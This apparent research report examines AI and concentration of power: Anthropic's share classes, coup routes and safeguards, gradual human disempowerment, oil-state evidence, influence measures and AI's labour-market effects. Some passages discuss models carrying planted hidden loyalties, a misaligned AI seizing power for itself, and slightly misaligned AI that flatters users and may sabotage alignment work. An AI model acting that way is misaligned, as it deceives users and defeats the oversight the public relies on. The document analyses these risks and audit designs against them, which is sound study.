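Corporate control is easier to examine, because companies that sell shares to the public have to publish their voting rules. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October, sets out what it calls a novel governance structure with five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, along with founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
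| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | A single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake | A single share that elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |

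The founders' share carries no right to profits, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. Founders can therefore give away nearly all their wealth without giving up control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that a majority of the co-founders must agree on how to vote the share, which means four while all seven remain. If they can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company, whereas the trust's share has no end date.

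Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes, but the trustees choose most of the board. On other matters, the trustees cannot outvote the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, that they and the employees can together overrule the trust, and that the trust takes over once enough founders leave.

According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, Anthropic wanted to help insulate its leaders from outside shareholders. This could protect a decision to delay a profitable but dangerous model, but it would equally protect a decision to release one. Founder control of this kind is quite common. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over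 the previous 45 years.

Voting rights do not determine who can copy a model's weights, approve a training run or give instructions to a system that only staff can use, though all of these matter for a coup. Four founders who win every vote would still need engineers to carry out a plan, and a rogue engineer might plant a hidden loyalty in a model without owning any shares. Amazon and Google have no votes through their Class N stock, but Stead and Hobbs report that these two companies and Microsoft control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A company that depends on such suppliers has to take their wishes into account.

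Employees can act as a check through their limited votes and their ability to refuse or resign. The second check will weaken if AI does more of the company's work. A familiar worry is that AI soldiers would obey orders that human soldiers might refuse. An AI company could lose this kind of check before an army does, because its own models already do much of its research and programming.

### Ways of studying the problem

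Past coups show who could have stopped a seizure of power and why they did or didn't. In August 1991, for example, hardliners tried to take control of the Soviet Union, but the attempt collapsed within days after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. A researcher can go through such a case person by person and ask whether AI could replace each one. Researchers can also use history to estimate base rates. 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies and that democracies rarely decline all the way into dictatorship.

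These rates come from a time when coups needed many people, which AI might change. They are a good starting point for forecasts of the next few years, but a poor guide to coups with a fully automated army. The record is also incomplete, because plots that ended quietly when the first person refused to take part may have left no trace.

Researchers use scenarios to study events that have no precedent. In one by 80,000 Hours, a fictional company called Apex AI automates its research in 2029, and the US government merges all American AI development under a council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president wants to block a merger that would give one firm 60% of the computing power behind US AI, the council's models predict that doing so would cause economic collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives don't need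 to seize control openly, although they could.

A story like this helps identify the step on which the outcome depends, in this case the council's reliance on one supplier for advice. A second, independent supplier might have changed the outcome. The story can't be used to estimate how likely that outcome is. Each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to happen exactly as written, so finding it convincing is a reason for some caution.

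Audits produce more direct evidence. In one design, researchers plant hidden loyalties in some models but not others, and auditors try to find them without knowing which models have them. The results show how often auditors detect a loyalty and how often they raise a false alarm, though only for the kinds of loyalty the researchers thought to plant. Auditors can also examine the organisation by checking who can change a model, who reviews the change and whether it would appear in the records. They could report the smallest number of people who could alter a deployed system without anyone else noticing, since a company where one person can do this has a problem regardless of its share structure.

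Legal analysis shows who may give which orders and where the rules have gaps. Soldiers generally have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and lawyers can ask what would provide that check in an automated unit. They can also work out whether emergency powers would let a president take over a company's models. This analysis covers only what the law permits, and a person planning a coup intends to break the law. Legal limits still matter because they give officials and judges a shared reason to refuse at the same moment.

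### Objections and replies

Some concentration might reduce other risks. A developer with no rivals would have less reason to neglect safety, a world under one government would have no wars between great powers, and fewer people could use dangerous AI to make a pathogen. 80,000 Hours accepts all three points and considers it unclear whether concentration would help or harm overall. Its main reply is that regulation, international agreements and better alignment could reduce the same dangers without a dictator.

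The objection also leaves out the transition from today's competition to a monopoly. Actors who expect a single winner have more to lose by coming second, so they may race harder and take greater risks. Anyone who used AI to seize power would also have to trust it to carry out the plan, with few other people able to supervise it. If the AI were misaligned, it would have an excellent opportunity to seize power for itself.

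Existing checks on power may hold. AI may turn out less powerful than scenarios of concentrated power assume, competition may keep capable models widely available, and people who already have power will fight to keep it. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes how AI agents could help citizens check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which now takes time and expertise. Fear that their AI systems are misaligned could also deter people from trying to seize power, at least until alignment improves.

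This is the best of the objections, because mature democracies have rarely fallen to coups. But that record is a much better reason to preserve the conditions behind it, including officials who can refuse orders and citizens who do not get all their information from one company, than to assume it will continue once those conditions are gone.

80,000 Hours finds the case that concentrated power might turn out well plausible but not very persuasive. In that case, AI could produce enough wealth for everyone to live comfortably, and a ruler who felt completely secure would have less reason to silence critics. 80,000 Hours objects that the people most willing to seize power may be unusually cruel or selfish, and that even a kind ruler would face no consequences for changing course. Its example of unchecked power is the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of Cambodia's population between 1975 and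 1979.

Research on this topic could also cause harm. Detailed accounts of how to stage a coup could inspire someone to attempt one, and talk of power grabs could persuade rivals to act before others do. This is a reason to favour work that plotters would find hard to use, such as methods for auditing models, over step-by-step plans for a coup. Because of this danger, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep concentration of power in mind rather than work on it directly, even though it ranks the problem among the world's most pressing.

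Finally, the forces behind concentration could be too strong to resist, especially if one developer gained overwhelming capabilities. Nobody knows yet whether they are, because hardly anyone has tried to resist them. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem, and as of September 2025 the only public grant programme it knew of was worth $4 million. Most powerful people would lose if somebody else took all the power, so they have a selfish reason to cooperate to prevent it.

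### Proposed safeguards

The main proposals from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar and from 80,000 Hours match the different routes to power fairly closely. Each has an obvious way to fail:

| Danger | Proposed safeguards | How they could fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader | Train government and military systems to follow the law, and buy them from several independent suppliers | The leader changes the law or has the systems retrained |
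| Hidden loyalties | Audit models for loyalties, and tighten security so that insiders cannot tamper with training | The auditors have weaker tools than the plotters, or work for them |
| Exclusive access | Share the strongest systems with legislators and outside auditors, and with the public where this is safe | Wider access gives dangerous abilities to more people |
| Slow concentration | Publish what AI systems can do and how developers use them, protect whistleblowers, and build data centres in more democracies | People learn what is happening but lack the power to change it |

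Training AI to follow the law is probably the most valuable of these safeguards for armies and police forces, because there AI replaces soldiers and officers who might have refused illegal orders. But if the AI must obey the government whenever the government and the courts disagree about the law, the training won't stop the government from using the AI illegally.

Another way to replace the lost refusals is to require many people to approve any important change to a military model. If 22 approvers each have an independent 20% chance of refusing an improper request, the chance that all of them agree is about 0.7%, the same as for the 1,000 participants in the original example. A small group of well-informed people can therefore protect as well as many soldiers, provided they are independent. They should come from different institutions, such as the courts, the legislature and the opposition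 parties, and no single leader should be able to dismiss them. Lawmakers would have to establish the group before the army automates, because until then a leader who wants to block it still needs other people's help.

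## Studying gradual loss of human influence

Companies, ministries and voters could each hand decisions to AI for good reasons and find, decades later, that people can no longer steer the economy or the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named this danger and contrasted it with the sudden takeovers that earlier work on AI catastrophe mostly described. Most safeguards against coups would not help, because they give someone the chance to refuse an improper order, and a gradual loss of influence may involve no such order.

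### The argument, claim by claim

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why institutions serve people at all. People vote and choose what to buy, but institutions also need them. An employer needs workers, a treasury needs taxpayers, a government needs officials who consent to carry out its policies, and a television channel needs an audience. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a short profile of the problem, breaks the argument into six claims:

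1. Economies, governments and other large systems roughly serve human interests. They also produce wars and pollution, but on the whole people have become richer and live longer.
2. Voting, consumer demand and the need for human labour and thought keep these systems in line.
3. A system that relies on AI for its labour and thought will serve people less well.
4. AI may win important roles partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly than people do, which makes the problem worse.
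5. When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to follow. Rich companies, for example, have long influenced governments.
6. People could lose their influence permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

The second claim supports most of the others, but it is hard to test because the causes it describes have usually operated together. Industrial countries that needed workers and taxpayers often also had elections and independent courts. To separate these causes, researchers need places where one of them was missing.

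Competition is supposed to explain why nobody stops the process, as in Critch and Russell's production web story. 80,000 Hours also describes a board that overrules its AI advisers and sees the share price fall, and officials who don't understand a public service well enough to change it. But keeping humans involved puts a company at a disadvantage only if some rivals are free to drop them. Regulators require two pilots on large passenger jets, so no airline loses business by paying for the second one. The pressure is harder to remove between states, which have no common regulator.

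The claim about culture is less familiar. In the past, a community that adopted very harmful beliefs tended to become poor or die out, and its beliefs disappeared too. If AI does the work, such a community could stay rich, so harmful beliefs could spread further than before.

Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though their lives may improve. In absolute disempowerment, they lose so much influence that they can't secure what they need to live. Evidence that people's share is shrinking is not evidence that they will lose this ability.

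*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a sequence in which people transfer authority to AI, then lose meaningful influence, then lose every realistic way to get it back. Evidence for one step does not establish the next, so the claim that the loss is permanent needs its own support. If a hospital stopped training radiologists, rebuilding the profession might take ten years, a serious loss but not a permanent one. A loss would be irreversible only if something kept people from rebuilding, such as an automated police force or a rival state that would overtake any country that tried.

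### One loop, through a state's budget

Suppose a state raises $100 billion a year, of which $80 billion comes from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. Twenty years later AI does most of the work, and $75 billion comes from taxes on the profits of a few AI companies. The figures are invented, but they show how the parts of the argument fit together:

1. A school programme that costs $1 billion used to add $4 billion to later wages. At a tax rate of 30%, it brought in $1.2 billion and paid for itself. After automation it adds only $500 million to wages and brings in $150 million. A $1 billion power station for data centres adds $6 billion to AI profits, which brings in $1.2 billion at a 20% rate. A treasury that looks only at revenue moves the money from schools to power stations.
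2. A general strike would once have cut off most of the state's income. Now it cuts off very little, while a company that pays a fifth of the budget can threaten to move its data centres abroad.
3. Ministers ask AI advisers which laws are holding back revenue. The advisers correctly name the rules that require human oversight, and parliament relaxes them.
4. AI produces most news and entertainment. Voters no longer work inside the institutions they are judging, so they find it harder to tell whether the new laws are good for them.
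5. With more electricity and fewer rules, AI takes over many of the remaining jobs. Its share of revenue rises to $85 billion, and citizens have even less bargaining power when the next budget comes round.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one system to make up for another shifts the burden. If governments tax AI and pay everyone an income, for example, people then depend on the state for what they used to get from employers. Someone who lives entirely on state payments has no earnings to fall back on if the payments stop.

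The first step in this loop is the weakest because it assumes that treasury officials care only about revenue. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and can't go on strike, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. They vote, and most workers expect to be pensioners one day. So votes can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need, as long as voters can tell what the government is doing and can remove it. The third and fourth steps therefore matter more than where the tax money comes from.

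### What oil states show

Rentier states, which live on resource income, are the closest existing comparison. The theory is that a government with oil money doesn't need to tax its citizens, so it has less reason to answer to them.

Much evidence supports part of this. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) describes an analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. Ross also reports that no country with high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960. But oil's most reliable effect is to keep existing autocracies in power, rather than to turn democracies into autocracies. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Most other minerals do not seem to have the same effect, and researchers disagree about how oil produces it.

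Some researchers doubt that resource wealth supports autocracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries using data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for it to do so. Other lasting differences between countries could explain why oil and autocracy often occur together. Andersen and Ross replied that this effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries began to collect oil profits that foreign companies had previously taken.

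If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who collects the money. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) points out that AI profits will probably move easily across borders. A country whose citizens all use a foreign company's AI could lose its wage tax revenue and gain almost nothing in return. Unlike Saudi Arabia, which has oil revenue to fund its government, such a country might be unable to pay its teachers.

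Writers on AI sometimes overstate the comparison. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent generously on citizens without letting them vote the government out. The Gulf states are better evidence that people can live comfortably while losing political influence or never gaining it. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* also uses Abu Dhabi as an example of a government that turned concentrated income into lasting public assets. Because Abu Dhabi is a monarchy, its example shows that a government can share wealth without sharing power.

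The comparison with oil states may understate the danger in one respect. Those states still need soldiers, police and clerks, and AI could replace many of them too.

Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* describes an experiment in a large Congolese city that tested the link between taxes and political voice more directly. The government sent property tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods out of 356. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Political participation, which Weigel measured by citizens' attendance at town hall meetings and the evaluations of the government they submitted, rose by about five percentage points, or 31%.

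Random selection makes this much better evidence of cause and effect than comparisons between countries. But the experiment introduced a tax where hardly anyone had paid one, and people who stop paying taxes after generations of voting may not lose interest in politics. It also measured what citizens did, whereas the argument about AI concerns what governments do in response. Weigel argued in a March 2019 draft, *Building State and Citizen*, that people took part because tax collection showed them that the state was capable. If so, a state that ran good services on AI revenue might keep its citizens engaged without taxing them.

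### Whether people would put up with it

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out how people notice what is happening, interpret it and organise against it. Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The workers AI displaces may also be better at organising than workers displaced in the past, since many are highly skilled professionals.

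Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party controls companies more tightly, so the same technology could lead to different results in each. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sharp break in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI. This break may happen before such AI exists. Predictions of disempowerment could even turn out wrong because they prompt people to prevent it.

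The objection about missing feedback is fair. Kulveit and colleagues say little about open conflict, and assume that an AI-assisted security apparatus would contain a revolt. Jedlička's history is better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed, since machine-breaking had little lasting effect. The Hollywood writers had leverage because studios still needed their scripts. If AI removes that leverage, resistance will be most effective early, while employers and governments still need people. Divergence between countries may not last either if the ones that automate fastest gain a military advantage.

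Jedlička's paper doesn't make its own forecast. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and that some paths could still end in disempowerment.

### Whether owners and voters could direct aligned AI

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report on coups, argues that if AI does all the work but owns nothing, all income goes to the people who own the AI. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the machines, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would still decide which culture to pay for, and honest AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose control. Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people might own much, but argues that this would concentrate power among humans.

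Defenders of the gradual argument reply that property rights exist only as long as a state enforces them, so owners who can no longer work would depend heavily on that state. They add that demand for culture depends on supply, because people learn what to want partly from what they watch and read. They also argue that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power in return for letting their AI systems take over afterwards.

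They also point out that formal power can become empty. For example, British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends them. One objection is that English kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war and executed Charles I, and opponents later drove out James II. The monarchy therefore shows that a title can outlast its power, but it is a poor example of rulers losing power without noticing.

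The hardest question for Davidson's side is whom a government's AI should obey. If it serves the state as an institution, officials may approve decisions that nobody really made. If it serves the president personally, it gives one person the obedient army and civil service that make a coup possible. AI could instead obey office-holders within limits that courts and parliaments can change, much as a good civil service does. That would keep voters involved, but somebody has to build such a system before officials rely on a different one.

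Davidson also warns against treating every handover as a loss, because humans can be selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI could carry out their wishes better than they could themselves. Davidson would leave most of this work for later, since a gradual problem becomes easier to understand as it unfolds and better AI could help with it. This is reasonable for detailed remedies but less convincing for measurement, because nobody can go back later and record how much influence people had in 2026.

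### Whether it is a separate danger

Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the argument depend on misaligned AI or end in power concentration. He guesses that a scenario where alignment is solved but all humans still lose influence is ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. If aligned AI serves humanity as a whole, gradual disempowerment is misalignment by definition. If aligned AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicting wishes tolerably well, Kulveit's side thinks the danger remains, while Davidson thinks it mostly goes away.

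Davidson describes one distinct version. In it, about 20 companies in several rival blocs sell AI that doesn't seek power but is slightly misaligned. Customers prefer products that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and they gradually adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control. Davidson found this more convincing than expected, but doubts that such partial alignment would last, because millions of AI systems would be researching the problem and would probably either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

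If a small elite keeps its influence and everyone else loses theirs, the result is power concentration as the previous section defined it. It still needs separate study because nobody plots to bring it about. An audit for hidden loyalties would find nothing wrong in a state whose budget slowly came to depend on AI profits. The argument that every human would lose influence, including the heads of the leading states and companies, is much weaker.

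### Measuring influence

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical paper on how an AI adviser can erode a person's control, sets four requirements for a useful measure of influence. The measure should not depend on assumptions about which goals people are likely to have. It should count only what people can steer, excluding good outcomes they would get anyway. Its values of zero and one should have clear meanings, and it should be able to express how much influence someone has lost.

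Existing measures of human influence have flaws. One, called POWER, averages how well a person could do across many possible goals. It depends on which goals researchers consider likely, and it gives a high score to someone who receives every reward whatever they do, as a citizen with a generous oil allowance might. Another, called empowerment, measures how strongly a person's actions affect what happens next, but ignores whether those effects help them. Someone confined to a room might score well because they can rearrange the furniture in many ways.

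For a government, a simple version is to compare how often a policy passes with and without majority support:

influence = P(policy passes | majority in favour) − P(policy passes | majority against)

Researchers can measure the public's influence on government by comparing how often popular and unpopular proposals become law. If 45% of popular proposals and 20% of unpopular ones pass, the difference is 25 percentage points. If the figures later move to 35% and 30%, the difference falls to five points. The argument that people will gradually lose influence predicts that the difference will shrink most where governments stop depending on wage taxes, so finding no such pattern would be evidence against it. This measure can mislead, because the difference stays large if AI-written media persuade the majority to want what the government already plans. Researchers therefore need to check whether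 opinion or policy moved first.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for each domain. The table includes several of them, along with the share of public revenue that comes from households, an indicator based on the comparison with oil states.

| Domain | Candidate indicator | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of output, counted separately from labour and capital | People may still direct the AI |
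| Economy | Money that AI systems spend without human approval | A person may have set strict limits in advance |
| State | Share of public revenue from wages and household spending | Norway has large oil revenues and remains democratic |
| State | Complexity of new laws, as a sign that only AI can follow them | Many laws were unreadable before AI |
| Culture | Share of popular content that AI mainly produced | Editors and audiences may still choose what spreads |
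| Culture | Time people spend with AI companions | It may replace television rather than friends |

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes combining cultural indicators into a Cultural Human Influence Index. The index has four parts: how much popular culture humans make, how much of the selection they do, how much they interact with one another, and how diverse AI-produced culture is compared with human culture. Each part gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

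An average like this can hide a loss. With equal weights, scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6 give an index of 0.675. If human production falls from 0.8 to 0.5 while diversity rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the index is still 0.675. Sahoo partly deals with this by requiring a review whenever any single part falls too far within 12 months. Local citizens' assemblies would help set the weights, which is democratic but makes countries hard to compare.

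### Telling delegation from lost control

None of these indicators shows whether people chose to hand over a decision. A patient who nearly always follows a surgeon's advice, for example, has not lost control of their health. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million AI conversations, likewise treats deference as harmful only when it distorts people's beliefs, values or actions.

One practical test of whether people have delegated decisions to AI or lost influence over them is whether they can still change how the AI decides. Suppose two cities let AI run their traffic lights. In the first, the council asks for longer crossing times near schools and gets them within a week. In the second, nobody on the staff understands the system, the contract forbids changes, and switching it off would block the city centre. The AI makes the same share of decisions in both cities, but only the second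 has lost influence over them.

Researchers could use drills to test how easily people can change or stop using an AI system. They could ask an agency to change the system's goal, reverse one of its decisions and run a service without it for a day, then record how long each task took, what it cost and who had to agree. Repeating the drill every year would show whether these tasks were getting harder. Researchers would still need to interpret any difficulty they found, because a hospital may be unwilling to switch off an AI simply because it saves lives. The worrying cases are those in which people want a change, understand what they would lose and still can't get it.

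### Signs that a study has assumed its conclusion

Several signs can help a reader or funder spot a study that would have found disempowerment whatever the evidence:

- The rate of decline is an input. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) sets the erosion of institutional capacity at 8% a year, which would halve it in just over eight years if nothing rebuilt it. Testing rates from 3% to 15%, as the paper does, changes the date but not the direction. One of the findings it cites in support is a skill loss of 10 to 15% a month, which would compound to at least 72% a year, so the evidence does not determine the figure.
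- Every feedback makes things worse. A fair model lets voters, unions, courts and rival companies push back, and reports how strong they would have to be to stop the decline.
- AI's gain counts automatically as a human loss. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that this step needs its own argument, and that few people have given one.
- The study leaves out benefits without saying so. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, also concentrates on harms, but states this openly and claims only that the resulting catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate.
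- No observation could count against the theory. Sahoo argues that cultural loss conceals itself, because it changes the preferences people would use to notice it. If complaints are evidence of loss and silence is evidence that the loss is complete, no survey could ever show that culture is healthy. A researcher could avoid this by recording what people want before they start using an AI product, and comparing them later with a randomly chosen group that went without it.
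- The study calls a loss irreversible without examining any way back. It should name the skills, laws or institutions people would need to recover their influence, and show what would stop them from rebuilding each one.

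## Studying jobs, incomes and the sharing of gains

Fears that people will lose their influence often start from a forecast that employers will stop needing them. That forecast involves three questions: whether AI displaces workers, whether total pay falls, and who receives the gains.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output a year and workers receive 60 of them as pay. Economists call this 60% the labour share. The other 40 go to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. AI then raises output by 30%, while the labour share falls to 45%:

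total pay before = 0.60 × 100 = 60

total pay after = 0.45 × 130 = 58.5

Total pay falls by 2.5% although the economy grows by almost a third. Capital owners' income rises by 79%, from 40 to 71.5.

The calculation leaves open whether anyone lost a job. If everyone kept theirs, average pay fell by 2.5%. If a tenth of workers lost theirs, the remaining workers earn about 8% more than before. It also leaves open who owns the capital, which could be millions of people with pensions or a few company founders.

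Pay can rise even when labour's share of income falls. In the example, total pay would have risen if output had grown by more than a third. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a rise in pay is the more likely outcome. They prove that in a competitive economy, wages peak at a particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Above that point, giving more tasks to machines raises wages even as labour's share falls. They estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialised countries are all above it, and that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Those years are a limited guide to AI, because machines then could do much less of the work.

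Employment and pay can also move in opposite directions within one occupation. Bengio and colleagues describe research on which parts of a job employers automate. If AI takes over the expert parts, more people can do the rest, so employment grows but pay falls. If AI takes over the parts beginners can do, the remaining work demands more skill, so pay rises but employment falls.

### Whether AI has displaced workers so far

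AI companies can see which tasks people give to their models. Anthropic, for example, matches requests to its Claude models with the tasks that make up each occupation, and separates users who hand over a task from those who work on it with the model. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combine such data with estimates of what models could do into a measure they call "observed exposure". This improves on estimates of capability alone, because people don't use AI for many of the tasks it can do. But the usage data cover only one company's customers, and they don't show how AI use affects employment. Heavy use by accountants could mean that firms need fewer accountants or that each one serves more clients.

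Researchers need employment records to find out what happens to the workers. Bengio and colleagues based their finding that AI had not affected total employment on national studies in Denmark and the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with more recent data from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

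Workers aged 22 to 25 have done worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15% by the same measure in July 2025. It exists mainly because employers are hiring fewer young people. There is no comparable gap for experienced workers.

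Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that these facts do not establish that AI is the cause. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. It also shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires. That could mean that something else is hurting graduate jobs, or it could be part of AI's own effect, since models are especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. Evidence for AI's role is that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, remains when technology firms are left out, and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

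Randomly assigning AI to whole companies would give stronger evidence, but researchers can seldom do this. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) found a good substitute in the timing of software contract reviews. They studied 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code on Microsoft-owned GitHub when the AI assistant GitHub Copilot launched for businesses in January 2023. These firms review their GitHub contracts on a fixed schedule and can add a new product much more easily during a review. They had set the schedule before Copilot existed, so the date of a firm's review should have been unrelated to its hiring plans.

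A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting to be reviewed, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. Only about a fifth of the firms had adopted Copilot because of the review, so the effect on those firms must have been several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adopting Copilot reduced their technical hiring by 29%, to about 39 hires a quarter instead of 55. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. The firms did not lay off more people, and their total technical headcount did not change. The reviews had no effect on hiring for non-technical jobs such as accountancy, so a general budget squeeze is an unlikely explanation.

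The study also helps explain why other research disagrees. Companies that adopted Copilot early were already hiring more people before it launched, so comparing them with other firms makes AI look good for employment. Comparing programmers with other occupations makes AI look worse for employment than it is, because firms that never adopted Copilot also cut their monthly hiring rate, from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022 to this wider slump.

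Their result applies to large firms. Graduates they turn away may find work at smaller firms, or the adopters may take business from competitors that then cut jobs, so the effect on the whole economy could be milder or worse. The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly suggested code and answered questions. Today's AI agents can finish programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Dillon works for Microsoft, which makes Copilot, though the finding does little to promote the product.

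*Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, a Brookings review of early studies, finds the evidence inconclusive and says it is too early to claim harm to particular groups. That still seems right for most groups but is too cautious for junior programmers at large companies.

The latest national figures provide little further evidence about causes. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). One month's figure is noisy, and unemployment can fall because people stop looking for work. Prices were also rising by 3.8% a year in October, and high costs can discourage hiring with or without AI.

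### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, 21% of the total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. They have blamed AI for 214,218 cuts since 2023. Even if AI caused all 142,393 of the 2026 cuts, they would be less than 0.1% of the roughly 160 million US jobs.

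The count is weak evidence of how many job cuts AI caused. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the count records employers' stated reasons and does not independently measure the causes. A company with falling sales may tell investors that AI is making it more efficient, while a company worried about its reputation may not mention AI. Many cuts also have several causes, and an announcement may mention only one.

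Monthly counts of job cuts that employers attribute to AI change too sharply to reflect AI's real effect on work. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November, more than 16 times as many as in October, but AI's ability to replace workers cannot have grown that much in a month. Employers may also announce cuts years before making them. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, notes that Procter & Gamble announced in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

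AI's share of announced job cuts rose partly because other cuts fell. Employers announced 41% fewer cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier, and government accounts for more than half of that drop. If the total had stayed the same, AI's share would be about 12% instead of 21%.

The count could also be too low, because a company that stops hiring junior workers has no layoffs to announce. Both the payroll data and the Copilot study suggest that employers have mostly adjusted by hiring less. The reasons companies give for the layoffs in the count are more useful for seeing which kinds of companies have started to plan around AI. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that in November these included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology companies.

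### Whether new work will appear

Economists who expect AI to create new work can cite the history of earlier machines. Those machines destroyed jobs, but they also made goods cheaper and created new tasks, and wages rose strongly in the long run. Bengio and colleagues report that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for freelance machine-learning programming grew by 24%.

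Wages can take decades to catch up with productivity. *Position*, the paper that proposes a tax on AI use, cites "Engel's Pause", a period from about 1790 to 1830 when British output per worker grew rapidly but real wages stagnated. Someone who started work at its start could have retired or died before pay improved.

Other economists expect lasting displacement if AI becomes better than people at nearly all tasks. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than a person, including tasks that do not exist yet. Power looms could replace weavers but could not keep accounts or drive trains, so people were still needed for new jobs of that kind. An AI system that learned new work as quickly as a person and cost less could take each new job as soon as it appeared. Machine-learning programming may be an early test, since AI created much of the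 demand for it and is now very good at programming.

People may still have work if AI becomes better at everything, but that work may not pay enough to live on. The common argument that they will have work assumes that computing power is scarce. If an AI system can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs, nobody will use it for bookkeeping, so people will keep the books. This reasoning about jobs is sound, but once there is enough computing power for both tasks, a bookkeeper cannot charge much more than it costs to run the AI. If that is $2 an hour, there may be plenty of bookkeeping jobs that pay too little to cover the rent. People could still earn more where customers want a human being, as they may in nursing or sport, or where the law requires one. Nobody knows how many workers such jobs could support.

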